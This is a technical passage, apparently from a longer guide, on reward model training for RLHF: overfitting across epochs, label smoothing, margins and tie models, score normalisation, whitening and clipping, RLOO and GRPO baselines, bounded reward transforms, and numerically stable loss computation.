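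### Why training loss falls while held-out loss rises

NormBT changes the size of each pair's gradient, but the gradient from a correctly ranked pair still always pushes towards a wider gap. Once the network orders every training pair correctly, doubling η doubles every gap and lowers every term of the training loss. It doesn't change the order of any pair, in or outside the training data. But it also doubles the negative gaps of held-out pairs in the wrong order, and the loss on these pairs grows almost in proportion to the size of the gap.

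Suppose a reward model orders 70% of held-out pairs correctly with a gap of 1 and the other 30% wrongly with a gap of −1. Its held-out loss is 0.61. If further training triples every gap, the accuracy is still 70%, but the loss rises to 0.95, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every response the same score. The loss is lowest when the gaps have size log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and larger gaps make the model overconfident.

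A network can also widen the gap on one pair without doing the same everywhere, so a single label can badly distort the scores. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three items whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first item with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The gap between the first two is then easy to estimate, but the best fit puts an infinite gap between the first and third, in favour of whichever wins their single comparison. The third item wins with probability 0.27, and then ends up with the highest score. Shared weights soften this failure of Ford's condition in a neural network, but most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label, like the first and third items here.

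Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, observed the process in real training. They trained reward models from Llama-3.2-1B for three epochs on two human preference datasets, PRISM and Community. Training loss dropped sharply at each epoch boundary. In the first epoch every pair is new, so the training loss is close to the loss on held-out pairs. From the second epoch onwards, the network has already adjusted to each pair. Validation loss and accuracy were best after one epoch. By the end of the third, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community.

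They also examined which pairs the extra training affected, using counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without a given pair. Models trained on a pair were more confident about it the more strongly people preferred the chosen response. Strength of preference predicted confidence much less well in models that had not trained on the pair. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models use their capacity on easy pairs, where widening the gap is a safe way to lower the loss, when they should be memorising difficult ones. On PRISM, the result follows partly from the loss used there, which required wider gaps for stronger preferences. The similar result on Community is better evidence because its loss had no such term.

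### The Command A recipe

A drop of two or three points is mild compared with what Cohere found. According to *Command A* (2025), its report on a 111-billion-parameter language model, reward models tend to memorise heavily, and a second epoch over the same data caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance". The report gives no curves or accuracies for the collapse, so its size is unknown.

Cohere responded by splitting the training into two stages with different data:

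| | Lower-quality data | High-quality data |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | about 4 million | about 350,000 |
| Source of labels | an ensemble of reward models | strength of human preference, model ensembles, or fixed values |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Peak learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Cohere first trained the reward model for one epoch on the larger, lower-quality dataset. It moved samples into this set when the ensemble's label contradicted the human annotators. In the high-quality set, the fixed labels were 0.999 for the most trusted pairs and 0.5 for trusted ties. The reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench. Cohere did not publish ablations, so it is unclear whether the order of the data, the lower learning rate or the labels contributed most.

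Repeated epochs do not always do harm. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained reward models with 44 million parameters for five epochs on noise-free labels, and their validation loss varied only slightly. The small networks and the clean labels may both explain this. When labels are consistent, a wide gap between the two responses' scores is often correct, and a small network has less room to memorise exceptions. With noisy human labels and a large network, a single epoch is the safer default, and the held-out loss can show whether a second one does harm.

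### What each change to the loss does to the target gap

Early stopping leaves the target score gap infinite, but other methods change it. These methods are easiest to compare by the gap at which each loss is lowest.

Label smoothing replaces the certain label with a probability of 1 − ε that the label is right:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

With label smoothing, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap Δ is σ(Δ) − (1 − ε). For ε = 0.1, it is zero when σ(Δ) = 0.9, at a gap of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, where the loss has its minimum of 0.33. The loss rises to 0.60 at a gap of 6 because the term for the opposite label, which has weight ε, grows with the gap. For a pair at a gap of 4, the plain loss would still widen the gap, with a gradient of magnitude 0.018, while the smoothed loss narrows it, with a gradient of magnitude 0.082.

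Below the target, label smoothing always reduces the gradient weight by ε. A pair at a gap of −1, for example, has a weight of 0.631 instead of the 0.731 it would have under the plain loss. This reduction is an unwelcome side effect for close pairs, whose gradients are already weak. Xie and colleagues describe label smoothing as a uniform weakening of the gradient, which is true only below the target.

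Soft labels use the same formula but give each pair its own probability q, so the target gap becomes log[q/(1 − q)]. Cohere's label of 0.999 gives a target of 6.9. This prevents infinite gaps but has little effect on gaps well below the target. At a gap of 4, the gradient that widens the gap is still 94% as large as under the plain loss. Zhu and colleagues instead take the soft labels from the reward model, moving every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction after each epoch. Pairs with many comparisons still reach the right gap, while a pair with only one has little influence.

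A margin has the opposite effect. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) used the loss −log σ(Δ − m), where m is larger if labellers rated the chosen response as much better. At a gap of 2, a margin of 1 raises the pair's weight from 0.119 to 0.269, so training keeps widening a gap that the plain loss would barely change. No finite gap minimises this loss either. According to the Llama 2 researchers, as quoted by Verhoeven and colleagues, the margin improved results on clearly different responses but made them worse on similar ones. A later variant multiplies the plain loss by m, which changes how much a pair counts but not its target.

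The losses also differ when labellers disagree. The last column below gives the best gap for a pair on which three in four labellers prefer the same response, and each label enters the loss in the same way:

| Loss for one label | Target gap, single label | Best gap, three in four agree |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, −log σ(Δ) | infinite | 1.1 |
| Weighted, −w log σ(Δ), as in NormBT | infinite | 1.1 |
| Margin of 1, −log σ(Δ − 1) | infinite | 1.8 |
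| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| Soft label of 0.999 | 6.9 | 1.1 |

If the loss includes a margin or label smoothing, the difference between two responses' scores is no longer the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. The policy also moves a different distance from the reference model at the same KL coefficient β than it would with a reward model trained on the plain loss.

Ties need a different treatment, because the Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for "equally good". Many developers discard tied pairs, which also discards the information that the two scores should be close. Rao and Kupper in 1967 and Davidson in 1970 added a third outcome to the model. Their probabilities for a win by y_w are:

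Rao–Kupper: P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(Δ − log θ), with θ ≥ 1

Davidson: P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = 1/[1 + exp(−Δ) + ν exp(−Δ/2)], with ν ≥ 0

Swapping the responses gives the probability that y_l wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The parameters θ and ν set how common ties are, and the developer can estimate them together with the scores. When the scores are equal, θ = 2 and ν = 1 each give a tie probability of one third. In the Rao–Kupper model, the loss for a decided pair is a margin loss with the same margin, log θ, for every pair. In Davidson's model, the odds of a win against a loss remain exp(Δ), so the score gap Δ is still the log-odds of a win among decided comparisons.

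In both models, a tied pair has a target gap of zero, but a decided pair still has an infinite one. Cohere's soft label of 0.5 also sets the target gap for ties to zero, and it gives a tied pair the same loss as Davidson's model with ν close to zero, apart from a constant. A developer who only needs scores therefore loses little by using the soft label. A tie model can also predict how often people will see no difference.

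Benchmark results do not clearly favour a margin or label smoothing over the plain loss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, reproduce figures from earlier work for the same Gemma model on Unified-Feedback. Set beside the results of Xie and colleagues, the RewardBench averages are:

| Loss | Xie and colleagues, Gemma, 80,000 pairs | Xie and colleagues, Llama, 80,000 pairs | Zhang and colleagues, Gemma, 400,000 pairs | Zhang and colleagues, Gemma, 40,000 pairs |
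|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.3 | 75.2 | 68.2 | 64.2 |
| Margin | 71.2 | 74.2 | 70.2 | 66.1 |
| Label smoothing | 70.0 | 74.4 | 70.6 | 61.1 |

The margin helped in the figures from Zhang and colleagues and hurt in those from Xie and colleagues. Label smoothing helped only with 400,000 pairs. The plain loss reached 72.3% with 80,000 pairs in one set-up and 68.2% with 400,000 in the other. This four-point difference is larger than any change a margin or label smoothing made within a column, so details such as the learning rate may matter more than the choice among these losses. To find out whether a margin or label smoothing helps, a developer has to tune the plain loss equally well and repeat both runs with several seeds.

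## Normalising reward scores for policy optimisation

The pairwise loss leaves the average score free, and a margin or label smoothing changes the size of the gaps. Before policy training, developers therefore usually convert the scores to a standard scale. The simplest conversion uses a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which the developer measures once, after the reward model's training has ended:

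z(x, y) = (r(x, y) − μ)/s

These normalisation constants stay fixed during policy training, so the same response always gets the same z. The conversion preserves the order of the scores and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. It discards the zero point and unit of the raw scores, but both can be recovered from μ and s.

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses μ = 6.639 and s = 2.161 for a reward model built on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so a raw score of 8.8 becomes 1. The high mean does not show that the responses are good. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reports results for reward models of three sizes, trained on the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues with four random seeds per size. Among the 2.8-billion-parameter models, the mean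 validation score had a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds, while the spread of scores within each model was much more stable, at 1.36 ± 0.21. A loss that fixes the unit of the scores but not their shift should produce this pattern.

### The responses that set the constants

Ziegler and colleagues chose μ and s so that the normalised scores of the reference policy's responses to the task's prompts had mean 0 and variance 1. This kept the scale consistent each time they retrained the reward model. The reference policy's responses are a sensible choice for estimating μ and s because policy training starts from that policy. The responses in the preference pairs are less suitable if other models wrote them.

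The sampling conditions also have to match those of policy training. Wang and colleagues first sampled responses without the chat template, the fixed layout that marks the user's and the model's turns. In these samples, the score differences they were measuring were 2.6 to 3.8 times too large, and they discarded the measurements.

Putting several reward models on a common scale requires normalising them on the same set of responses. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) subtracted a gold reward from a proxy reward, which makes sense only if both are in the same unit. They normalised every reward model on the pooled responses of three supervised policies to held-out prompts.

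A pooled standard deviation mixes differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. Suppose prompt averages have a standard deviation of 2.0, and the scores of responses to any one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.8. The pooled value is √(2.0² + 0.8²) ≈ 2.15. Most of it comes from the prompt averages, which include the arbitrary shift c(x). But a policy chooses only among responses to the same prompt, and after the division their scores have a standard deviation of just 0.37. Another reward model with the same s but more variation within prompts could have a much stronger effect on the policy. A developer who samples several responses per prompt can avoid this problem by subtracting each prompt's mean before measuring s.

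Dividing by s also removes information about confidence. Huang and colleagues reported a score standard deviation of 1.36 at 2.8 billion parameters and 1.91 at 6.9 billion. In the Bradley-Terry formula, gaps of those sizes correspond to preference probabilities of 80% and 87%, but after division both gaps equal 1. Similarly, if a reward model's gaps are small because its labellers often disagreed, division enlarges them to match those of a model trained on near-unanimous choices.

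### What a score of zero means

Ziegler and colleagues' constants give the reference policy's responses an average score of zero. Stiennon and colleagues instead shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. The InstructGPT researchers did the same with their labellers' demonstration responses. Such a shift doesn't rescale the scores, so the differences between them are still log-odds. Huang and colleagues implemented it by computing the mean score of all the human-written summaries and correcting for it with a bias in the linear head.

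A positive score then means "better than the average demonstration", which is easier to interpret than a comparison with the reference policy. But the average is taken over all prompts. Huang and colleagues report a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's scores for summaries of individual Reddit posts. On a post about unwanted feelings for a friend, the human summary scores −1.66 and the trained policy's summary 2.87. On a post about a quarrel over a loud television, the human summary scores 1.34 and the policy's 1.33. Both of the policy's summaries score well above zero, but the difference from the human summary is about 4.5 in the first case and almost zero in the second. To compare a response with a human answer to the same prompt, one has to subtract that answer's score.

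Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set the zero point during the reward model's training by adding a centring term to the pairwise loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(Δ_i) + (λ/n) Σ [r(x_i, y_w,i) + r(x_i, y_l,i)]²

The weight λ is small and positive. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning, provides this term through the `center_rewards_coefficient` setting, and its documentation recommends a value of 0.01.

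For a single pair, the term affects only the midpoint of the two scores. The South African answers score 1.3 and −0.7, which sum to 0.6, so the term adds 0.0036 to the loss at λ = 0.01. Scores of 1 and −1 have the same gap but would add nothing. Scores of 6.3 and 4.3 also have the same gap but would add 1.12, far more than the pairwise loss of 0.127, so training would quickly pull them down.

Rankings complicate this. For K responses to one prompt, the squared sums over all pairs add up to

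(K − 2) Σ r_k² + (Σ r_k)²

The first part vanishes when there are only two responses, leaving the squared total. With more responses, it also penalises the size of the scores, which narrows the gaps between them. For example, the scores of three responses can sum to zero in every pair only if all three are zero. At λ = 0.01 this effect is mild, but the penalty no longer just shifts the scores by a constant.

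Unlike a single fixed mean, the centring term also acts on each prompt separately, but it does not make scores comparable between prompts. If labellers compared two excellent answers to one prompt and two poor answers to another, training pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero, so the better poor answer can outscore the worse excellent one.

### Exchanging the scale for the KL coefficient

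Substituting z into the policy objective gives

E[z] − β KL = (1/s) × (E[r] − βs × KL) − μ/s

The last term is the same for every policy, and the positive factor 1/s does not change which policy is best. Training on standardised scores with coefficient β therefore has the same optimum as training on raw scores with coefficient βs.

Wang and colleagues trained their policies with β = 0.005 on standardised scores. One standard unit is a raw gap of 2.161, which corresponds to a predicted preference of σ(2.161) = 90%, so the equivalent β on raw scores is 0.005 × 2.161 = 0.0108. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.05 on scores that they had shifted but not rescaled. Given the spread of their 6.9-billion-parameter model's scores, this is equivalent to about 0.026 on standardised scores. Their penalty was therefore about five times as strong in standard units, although the reported values differ by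 a factor of ten.

The equivalence holds at the optimum, but the path towards it can differ. Doubling the scores doubles their push on the policy from the first update. Halving β has almost no effect at first, because the penalty is zero while the policy still equals the reference policy. Wang and colleagues continued training with a reward model that gave formatting higher scores, setting β to 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01. The policies at first added formatting at similar rates, between 0.12 and 0.15 elements per step. The eventual increase was 7.4 elements per response at the lowest β and 3.9 at the highest. In the exact solution, quadrupling β would have cut the increase from 7.4 to about 1.9.

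Their results also show how a change in scale can go unnoticed. They had normalised six retrained versions of one reward model with the original constants, and the within-prompt spread of scores ranged from 0.97 to 1.56 times that of an unchanged copy. When they repeated the runs with equal spreads, the extra response length under the three widest-spread models fell from 134 to 68 tokens, though part of that drop came from longer responses in the comparison runs. At fixed β, a wider spread both speeds up learning and weakens the penalty relative to the reward, so the result cannot separate the two effects. An optimiser such as Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, would cancel some of the difference in speed but would not restore the balance between reward and penalty.

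A developer who replaces a reward model therefore has to choose between keeping the old normalisation constants and measuring new ones. If the developer keeps the old constants, a change in the spread of scores will change how strongly the reward affects training. Measuring new constants prevents this but hides any change in the reward model's confidence.

Another option is to fix the distance from the reference policy and let β follow. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β after each batch:

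β_new = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

Here e is the relative deviation of the KL divergence from its target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. The coefficient can change by at most 2% per batch, so making up for a forgotten division by 2.161 takes about 39 of the nearly 2,000 batches in their style runs. With such a controller, the scale of the scores matters mainly at the start.

### Why a constant shift can matter in practice

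Subtracting μ leaves the ideal optimum unchanged, but it can change how easily training approaches that optimum. Policy-gradient algorithms multiply the gradient of each response's log-probability by its score minus a baseline b:

(r(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y|x)

On average, ∇ log π(y|x) is zero over the policy's own responses, so the baseline b does not affect the expected update, but it does affect the noise. With raw scores that have a mean of 6.639 and a standard deviation of 2.161, nearly every response has a large positive multiplier, so the algorithm raises the probability of almost any response it samples. Only the differences between these increases distinguish higher-scoring responses from lower-scoring ones. Subtracting the mean score reduces the mean square of the multiplier from 6.639² + 2.161² ≈ 48.7 to 2.161² ≈ 4.7. If the size of ∇ log π(y|x) is unrelated to the score, the variance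 of the update falls by a factor of about ten.

PPO's baseline is the prediction of its value network. This network can learn an offset of 6.6, but until it does, its predictions are wrong by a large constant. Many developers start the value network from the reward model, which already has roughly the right level. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) compared this with starting from the supervised model and a random head. The two converged to similar results and differed mainly in early stability. Training the value network alone before the policy's first update made optimisation steadier. An offset therefore mostly affects the first updates.

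A fixed penalty is a lasting problem because its effect depends on the zero point of the reward scores. Huang and colleagues gave a score of −1 to every summary that did not finish within the length limit. The reward model learns to score a response only at the marker that ends the text, so an unfinished summary has no valid score. A score of −1 is a severe penalty when the average is 4.8. However, in the two examples above, the summaries of a small supervised policy score −3.4 and −4.0, so on that scale the policy would gain by never finishing. A developer can prevent this by setting the penalty relative to the measured scores, for example at three standard deviations below the reference policy's mean.

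### Whitening, running statistics and clipping

Instead of measuring constants in advance, a developer can normalise each batch by its own mean m and standard deviation d. Practitioners call this whitening. In the code that Huang and colleagues reproduce from Ziegler and colleagues, whitening has two versions:

mean removed: (v − m)/d

mean restored: (v − m)/d + m

PPO applies the version with the mean restored to rewards and the version with the mean removed to advantages. (An advantage is a reward minus the baseline it is compared with. Huang and colleagues' prose assigns the software setting to the two versions the other way round, but the printed code adds the mean back when shift_mean is false.)

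The difference matters because this code assigns rewards to individual tokens. The last token of a response carries the score, and every token carries its share of the KL penalty. In a batch of 30-token responses that each score 4.5 with no KL penalty, the mean over tokens is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.81. Normalisation turns a reward of zero into −0.19 if the mean is removed and −0.04 if it is restored. Extra tokens lower a response's total reward in both cases, but by about five times as much when the mean is removed. If the mean were negative, removing it would reward extra tokens.

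Huang and colleagues found that reward whitening shortened the policy's summaries and that GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. The small penalty per token may have contributed to the shortening, although they did not test this. Among summaries of similar length, policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well, so these results give no reason to add whitening by default.

Because these rewards already include the KL penalty, whitening divides the score and the penalty by the same number. This changes the size of the update but not the balance between score and penalty. If a developer instead normalises the scores before subtracting the penalty, the equivalent coefficient on raw scores is β times the current standard deviation. For example, if β is 0.005 and the standard deviation falls from 2.161 to 1.0 as the policy's responses become more alike, the equivalent coefficient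 falls from 0.0108 to 0.005, which weakens the penalty by about half without any change in the settings.

Running statistics, which average over past batches, slow such changes but do not remove them. They also hide progress, because the running mean rises as the policy improves and the normalised score stays near zero. The developer therefore has to log raw scores, or scores on a fixed scale, to see whether training has raised them.

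Zheng and colleagues tested several of these methods with a 7-billion-parameter policy on Chinese prompts. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference, and training still collapsed into a few high-scoring patterns. They had more success when they also subtracted the mean and clipped the result:

z̃ = clip[(r − m)/d, −δ, δ]

Clipping replaces any value beyond ±δ with the nearer limit. This kept training stable for a time, even at δ = 0.3, but the warning signs still rose slowly, which suggested a later collapse. Wider limits let the policy change more and reach higher scores, though its responses were not necessarily better in manual evaluation. Zheng and colleagues recommended combining loose clipping with other constraints. Their final recipe normalises and clips scores using running statistics, then adds a KL penalty, which they found critical for long runs.

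If the normalised scores follow a bell curve, 76% of them lie outside a limit of 0.3, so most responses receive either 0.3 or −0.3. The policy learns whether a response was above or below average, but a response half a standard deviation above average receives the same reward as one three standard deviations above. With δ = 3, clipping would affect only about 0.3% of scores, limiting extreme outliers and discarding little other information.

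### Comparing responses to the same prompt

RLOO and GRPO take their baselines from the scores of several responses to the same prompt. For K responses with mean score r̄, RLOO's advantage is:

A_i = r_i − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j = (K/(K − 1)) (r_i − r̄)

With RLOO, scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give advantages of −4, −1.33, 1.33 and 4. Any shift c(x) that the group shares cancels, so subtracting μ beforehand has no effect. A response's own score does not enter its baseline, which keeps the expected gradient correct. The scale of the scores does not cancel, so s or a suitable β is still needed. Both studies from the Wang groups used RLOO with eight responses per prompt, on scores standardised with fixed constants and without further division.

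GRPO in its standard form divides by the group's standard deviation as well:

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/s_x

Multiplying all the scores by a constant now changes nothing, as Wang and colleagues point out. This is convenient when a developer often switches reward models. However, the standard deviation s_x differs from prompt to prompt, so dividing by it also removes meaningful differences.

Normalising scores within each group removes the size of the gaps between them. For example, one group of responses might score 6.640, 6.641, 6.642 and 6.643, and another 2, 4, 6 and 8, where the gaps are 2,000 times larger. Their means are 6.6415 and 5, and their standard deviations are 0.00112 and 2.236. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Yet the reward model predicts that people would choose the best response over the worst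 50.1% of the time in the first group and 99.8% of the time in the second.

Gaps of a thousandth are hardly ever information about quality. Huang and colleagues found that padding the prompt on the left instead of the right changed the scores of a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model by 0.0005 on average. They reasonably call this negligible. Under GRPO, it is half the distance between neighbours in the close group. (If all the scores are equal, the division has no defined result, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.)

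*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops both the division by s_x and GRPO's division by response length. The argument concerns questions with checkable answers, where the reward is 1 or 0. If one of eight answers is correct, s_x is 0.33 and the correct answer receives an advantage of 2.65. If four are correct, s_x is 0.5 and each correct answer receives 1. Dividing by s_x thus gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never answers correctly.

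This extra weight is defensible for checkable answers, since a rare correct solution is valuable and the checker is seldom wrong. It is much harder to defend for learned scores, where a narrow spread often means that the reward model cannot distinguish between the responses. Without the division, the advantages are those of RLOO multiplied by (K − 1)/K, and the scale of the scores matters again. Dividing by one fixed s instead of s_x sets that scale while preserving the difference between groups with narrow and wide spreads.

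| Method | Largest advantage, scores 2 to 8 | Largest advantage, scores 6.640 to 6.643 | What the method discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, raw scores | 4.00 | 0.002 | The prompt's average score |
| RLOO, scores divided by s = 2.161 | 1.85 | 0.0009 | The prompt's average score and the log-odds unit |
| GRPO | 1.34 | 1.34 | The prompt's average score and the size of its spread |
| Dr. GRPO, raw scores | 3.00 | 0.0015 | The prompt's average score |

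The place of the KL penalty matters for GRPO too. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, a coefficient of 0.005 is equivalent to 0.005 × s_x on raw scores. That is 0.011 for the wide group and 0.0000056 for the close one, so the penalty barely restrains the policy where the scores are least informative. If the developer instead subtracts the penalty from the scores before the division, GRPO scales both by the same factor, and the balance between them still depends on the raw scale of the scores.

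### Bounded transforms

All the methods so far except clipping are linear within a group, so a score gap twice as large gives twice the advantage. A bounded transform limits the advantage a very high score can produce. This can be useful because extreme scores are often reward model errors, and because an answer already much better than needed has little room for real improvement.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a transform from the Bradley-Terry formula:

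u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The reference score r_ref(x) marks the level that counts as good enough on that prompt. The transformed reward is the log-probability that people would prefer the response to one at that level. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability itself. Their method, Preference As Reward, compares a response with the scores of M responses from the reference policy and takes the average:

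u(x, y) = (1/M) Σ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_m))

The two transforms treat poor responses differently. With a single reference response, they give these rewards:

| Raw score minus reference score | Log-sigmoid | Preference As Reward |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.02 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| 6 | −0.002 | 0.998 |

Under the log-sigmoid, improving a response's score from −4 to −2 raises the reward by 1.89, close to the raw increase of 2, while improving it from 2 to 4 adds only 0.11. Training therefore concentrates on improving bad responses. Under Preference As Reward, either improvement adds 0.10, and an improvement of the same size adds the most near the reference score. Making a very poor response slightly better therefore adds little reward, which could slow training if the policy starts far below the reference.

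The bound also limits the ideal policy. Inserting the log-sigmoid into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))^(1/β)

Since σ(0) is one half and σ never exceeds 1, a response's odds relative to a response at the reference level can increase by a factor of at most 2^(1/β). At β = 0.1, this limit is 1,024, whereas with raw scores, a response 6 points above the reference would gain a factor of e⁶⁰. For Preference As Reward, the largest possible factor between any two responses is e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Both limits apply even if the reward model gives nonsensical text a score of 100.

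With a non-linear transform, the zero point matters because shifting every score by a constant changes which responses lie on the flat part of the curve. A single fixed μ is therefore not enough when c(x) varies between prompts. Subtracting a reference score from the same prompt cancels c(x). The unit also matters, because the interpretation as a probability requires raw log-odds, and dividing the scores by s first would flatten the curve.

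The reference level has to suit the policy. If it is far too low, nearly every response lies on the flat part of the log-sigmoid and the policy learns little. If it is far too high, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line and does not dampen high scores until the policy has improved greatly. Even with a good reference, the transform compresses deserved high scores as much as false ones, so it removes much of the difference between good and excellent responses along with the errors.

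GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which can undo the bound. Suppose four responses score 6, 7, 8 and 9 points above the reference. Preference As Reward gives them all between 0.9975 and 0.9999, which correctly leaves almost nothing to gain. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation of 0.0009 turns these rewards into advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. A developer who wants to keep the effect of the bound has to omit the division.

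### Combining several rewards

Many training runs combine a helpfulness score with a safety score, a length penalty or the result of a software check. If one reward has a standard deviation of 2.161 and another of 0.4, their unweighted sum varies mostly with the first. A developer who standardises each reward with its own fixed constants before adding them can set priorities through explicit weights. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* uses the average of two standardised reward models as its gold reward.

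If two standardised rewards have correlation ρ, their average has a standard deviation of √((1 + ρ)/2), which is less than 1 unless ρ = 1. The two gold models had a correlation of 0.925, so the standard deviation of their average is 0.98, which is close enough to 1 to need no correction. For two uncorrelated rewards it would be 0.71, and keeping the same β would make the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward.

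Shifting each reward by an arbitrary amount for a given prompt doesn't change how their sum ranks the responses, but it can change the ranking under other combinations. Some developers take the minimum of several reward models' scores, so that a response has to satisfy all of them. If one model averages 6.6 and another 0.9, the minimum almost always comes from the second. Subtracting a fixed constant from each model's scores removes this overall difference but leaves the shifts c(x), which vary by prompt and by model and can still determine which model supplies the minimum. Such ensembles therefore especially need a centring term or reference scores from the same prompt.

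The log-sigmoid is another way to favour responses that do well on every criterion. It is meant to prevent a very high score on one criterion from making up for a failure on another. If the criteria are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the log-probability that the response meets all of them. Suppose one response scores 6 points above the reference for helpfulness and 2 below it for safety, while another scores 1 above it on both. The first response has the higher raw sum (4 against 2), but the second has the higher transformed sum (−0.63 against −2.13).

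When responses are scored on several rewards, group normalisation can give different advantages depending on whether the rewards are added before or after it. GRPO usually adds the rewards first and normalises the total. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 for a correct answer and 0 or 1 for a correct format. If one response fails both checks and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the other passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1 in both cases. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward within the group before adding them, which gives −1 and 1 in the first case but −2 and 2 in the second, so passing both checks earns a larger advantage. A further normalisation over the whole batch sets the overall scale and keeps this ratio.

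This clearly helps with pass-or-fail checks, but with learned scores, the problem of the close group now arises separately for each reward. Suppose four responses have helpfulness scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and tone scores of 6.643, 6.642, 6.641 and 6.640. Normalising each reward within the group gives two sets of advantages that are exact opposites, so they sum to zero for every response, and a difference of 0.003 points in tone cancels a difference of 6 points in helpfulness. Adding the scores before normalising, or dividing each reward by its own fixed s, would have preserved the helpfulness ranking.

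## Checking that scores are finite and correctly computed

Policy training and best-of-n sampling both rely on every score being finite and matched to the right response. Either condition can fail without an error message.

Computers store real numbers in formats with limited range and precision. When a result exceeds the range, the computer records infinity. When a result is undefined, as with 0/0, ∞ − ∞ or 0 × ∞, it records NaN, short for "not a number". Arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, and any test of whether a NaN is greater than, less than or equal to something is false. If a chosen response scores NaN, the usual accuracy test r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l) counts the pair as wrong, and the fault appears only as slightly lower accuracy.

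In a reward model, infinity arises when a hidden state exceeds the largest value its number format can represent, or when the loss takes the exponential of a large number. This often leads to NaN, as when both scores in a pair are +∞ and the loss subtracts one from the other. NaN can also come from the attention layers, which mask padding by setting its attention logits to −∞. If a row contains only padding, its maximum is −∞, and the softmax produces NaN when it subtracts that maximum from each entry.

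### A loss that overflows when its true value is 12

The most direct way to code the pairwise loss is −log(1/(1 + exp(−Δ))). If Δ is −12, the true loss is 12.000006. But in float16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504, exp(12) ≈ 162,755 overflows to infinity. The fraction then becomes 0, its logarithm is −∞, and the loss is infinite. The gradient should have a magnitude of almost 1, but the chain rule multiplies an infinite derivative by a zero one, so the computed gradient is NaN.

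The overflow begins at a gap of about −log(65,504) = −11.1 in float16 and about −88.7 in float32, the standard 32-bit format. Real scores can differ by enough to reach the float16 limit. Huang and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter reward models whose validation scores ran from −3.0 to 11.8 on average, a range of 14.8.

For a negative gap, taking the factor exp(−Δ) out of the logarithm gives −Δ + log(1 + exp(Δ)). One formula covers both signs:

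L = max(−Δ, 0) + log(1 + exp(−|Δ|))

The exponent −|Δ| is never positive, so exp(−|Δ|) stays between 0 and 1. At Δ = −12, the loss terms max(−Δ, 0) and log(1 + exp(−|Δ|)) are 12 and about 0.000006. Code should compute the second term with log1p(exp(−|Δ|)), which avoids rounding 1 + exp(−|Δ|) to 1 when the exponential is tiny.

Numerical libraries provide this calculation as a log-sigmoid function, and EasyDeL (2025), an open-source training library, uses it for both the plain and the margin loss. The function prevents numerical errors only in the loss calculation. If the network has already produced two infinite scores of the same sign, their difference is NaN before the function receives it.

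### How one bad score reaches the whole batch

Huang and colleagues trained their policies on batches of 512 responses. If the code whitens such a batch and one score is NaN, the mean and standard deviation are NaN, and so are all 512 normalised rewards. A single infinite score has the same effect, because the mean is then infinite and subtracting it from that score gives ∞ − ∞, which is NaN. The next update makes the policy's weights NaN, and they stay NaN in every later update. Group normalisation limits the NaN to one prompt's advantages, but the loss averages over all prompts, so the gradient is still NaN.

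If all the scores in a group are equal, normalising them would give 0/0, which GRPO avoids by adding a small constant to the denominator. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, train coding agents on tests that return 0 or 1, so every attempt in a group can fail, in which case they all get an advantage of 0.

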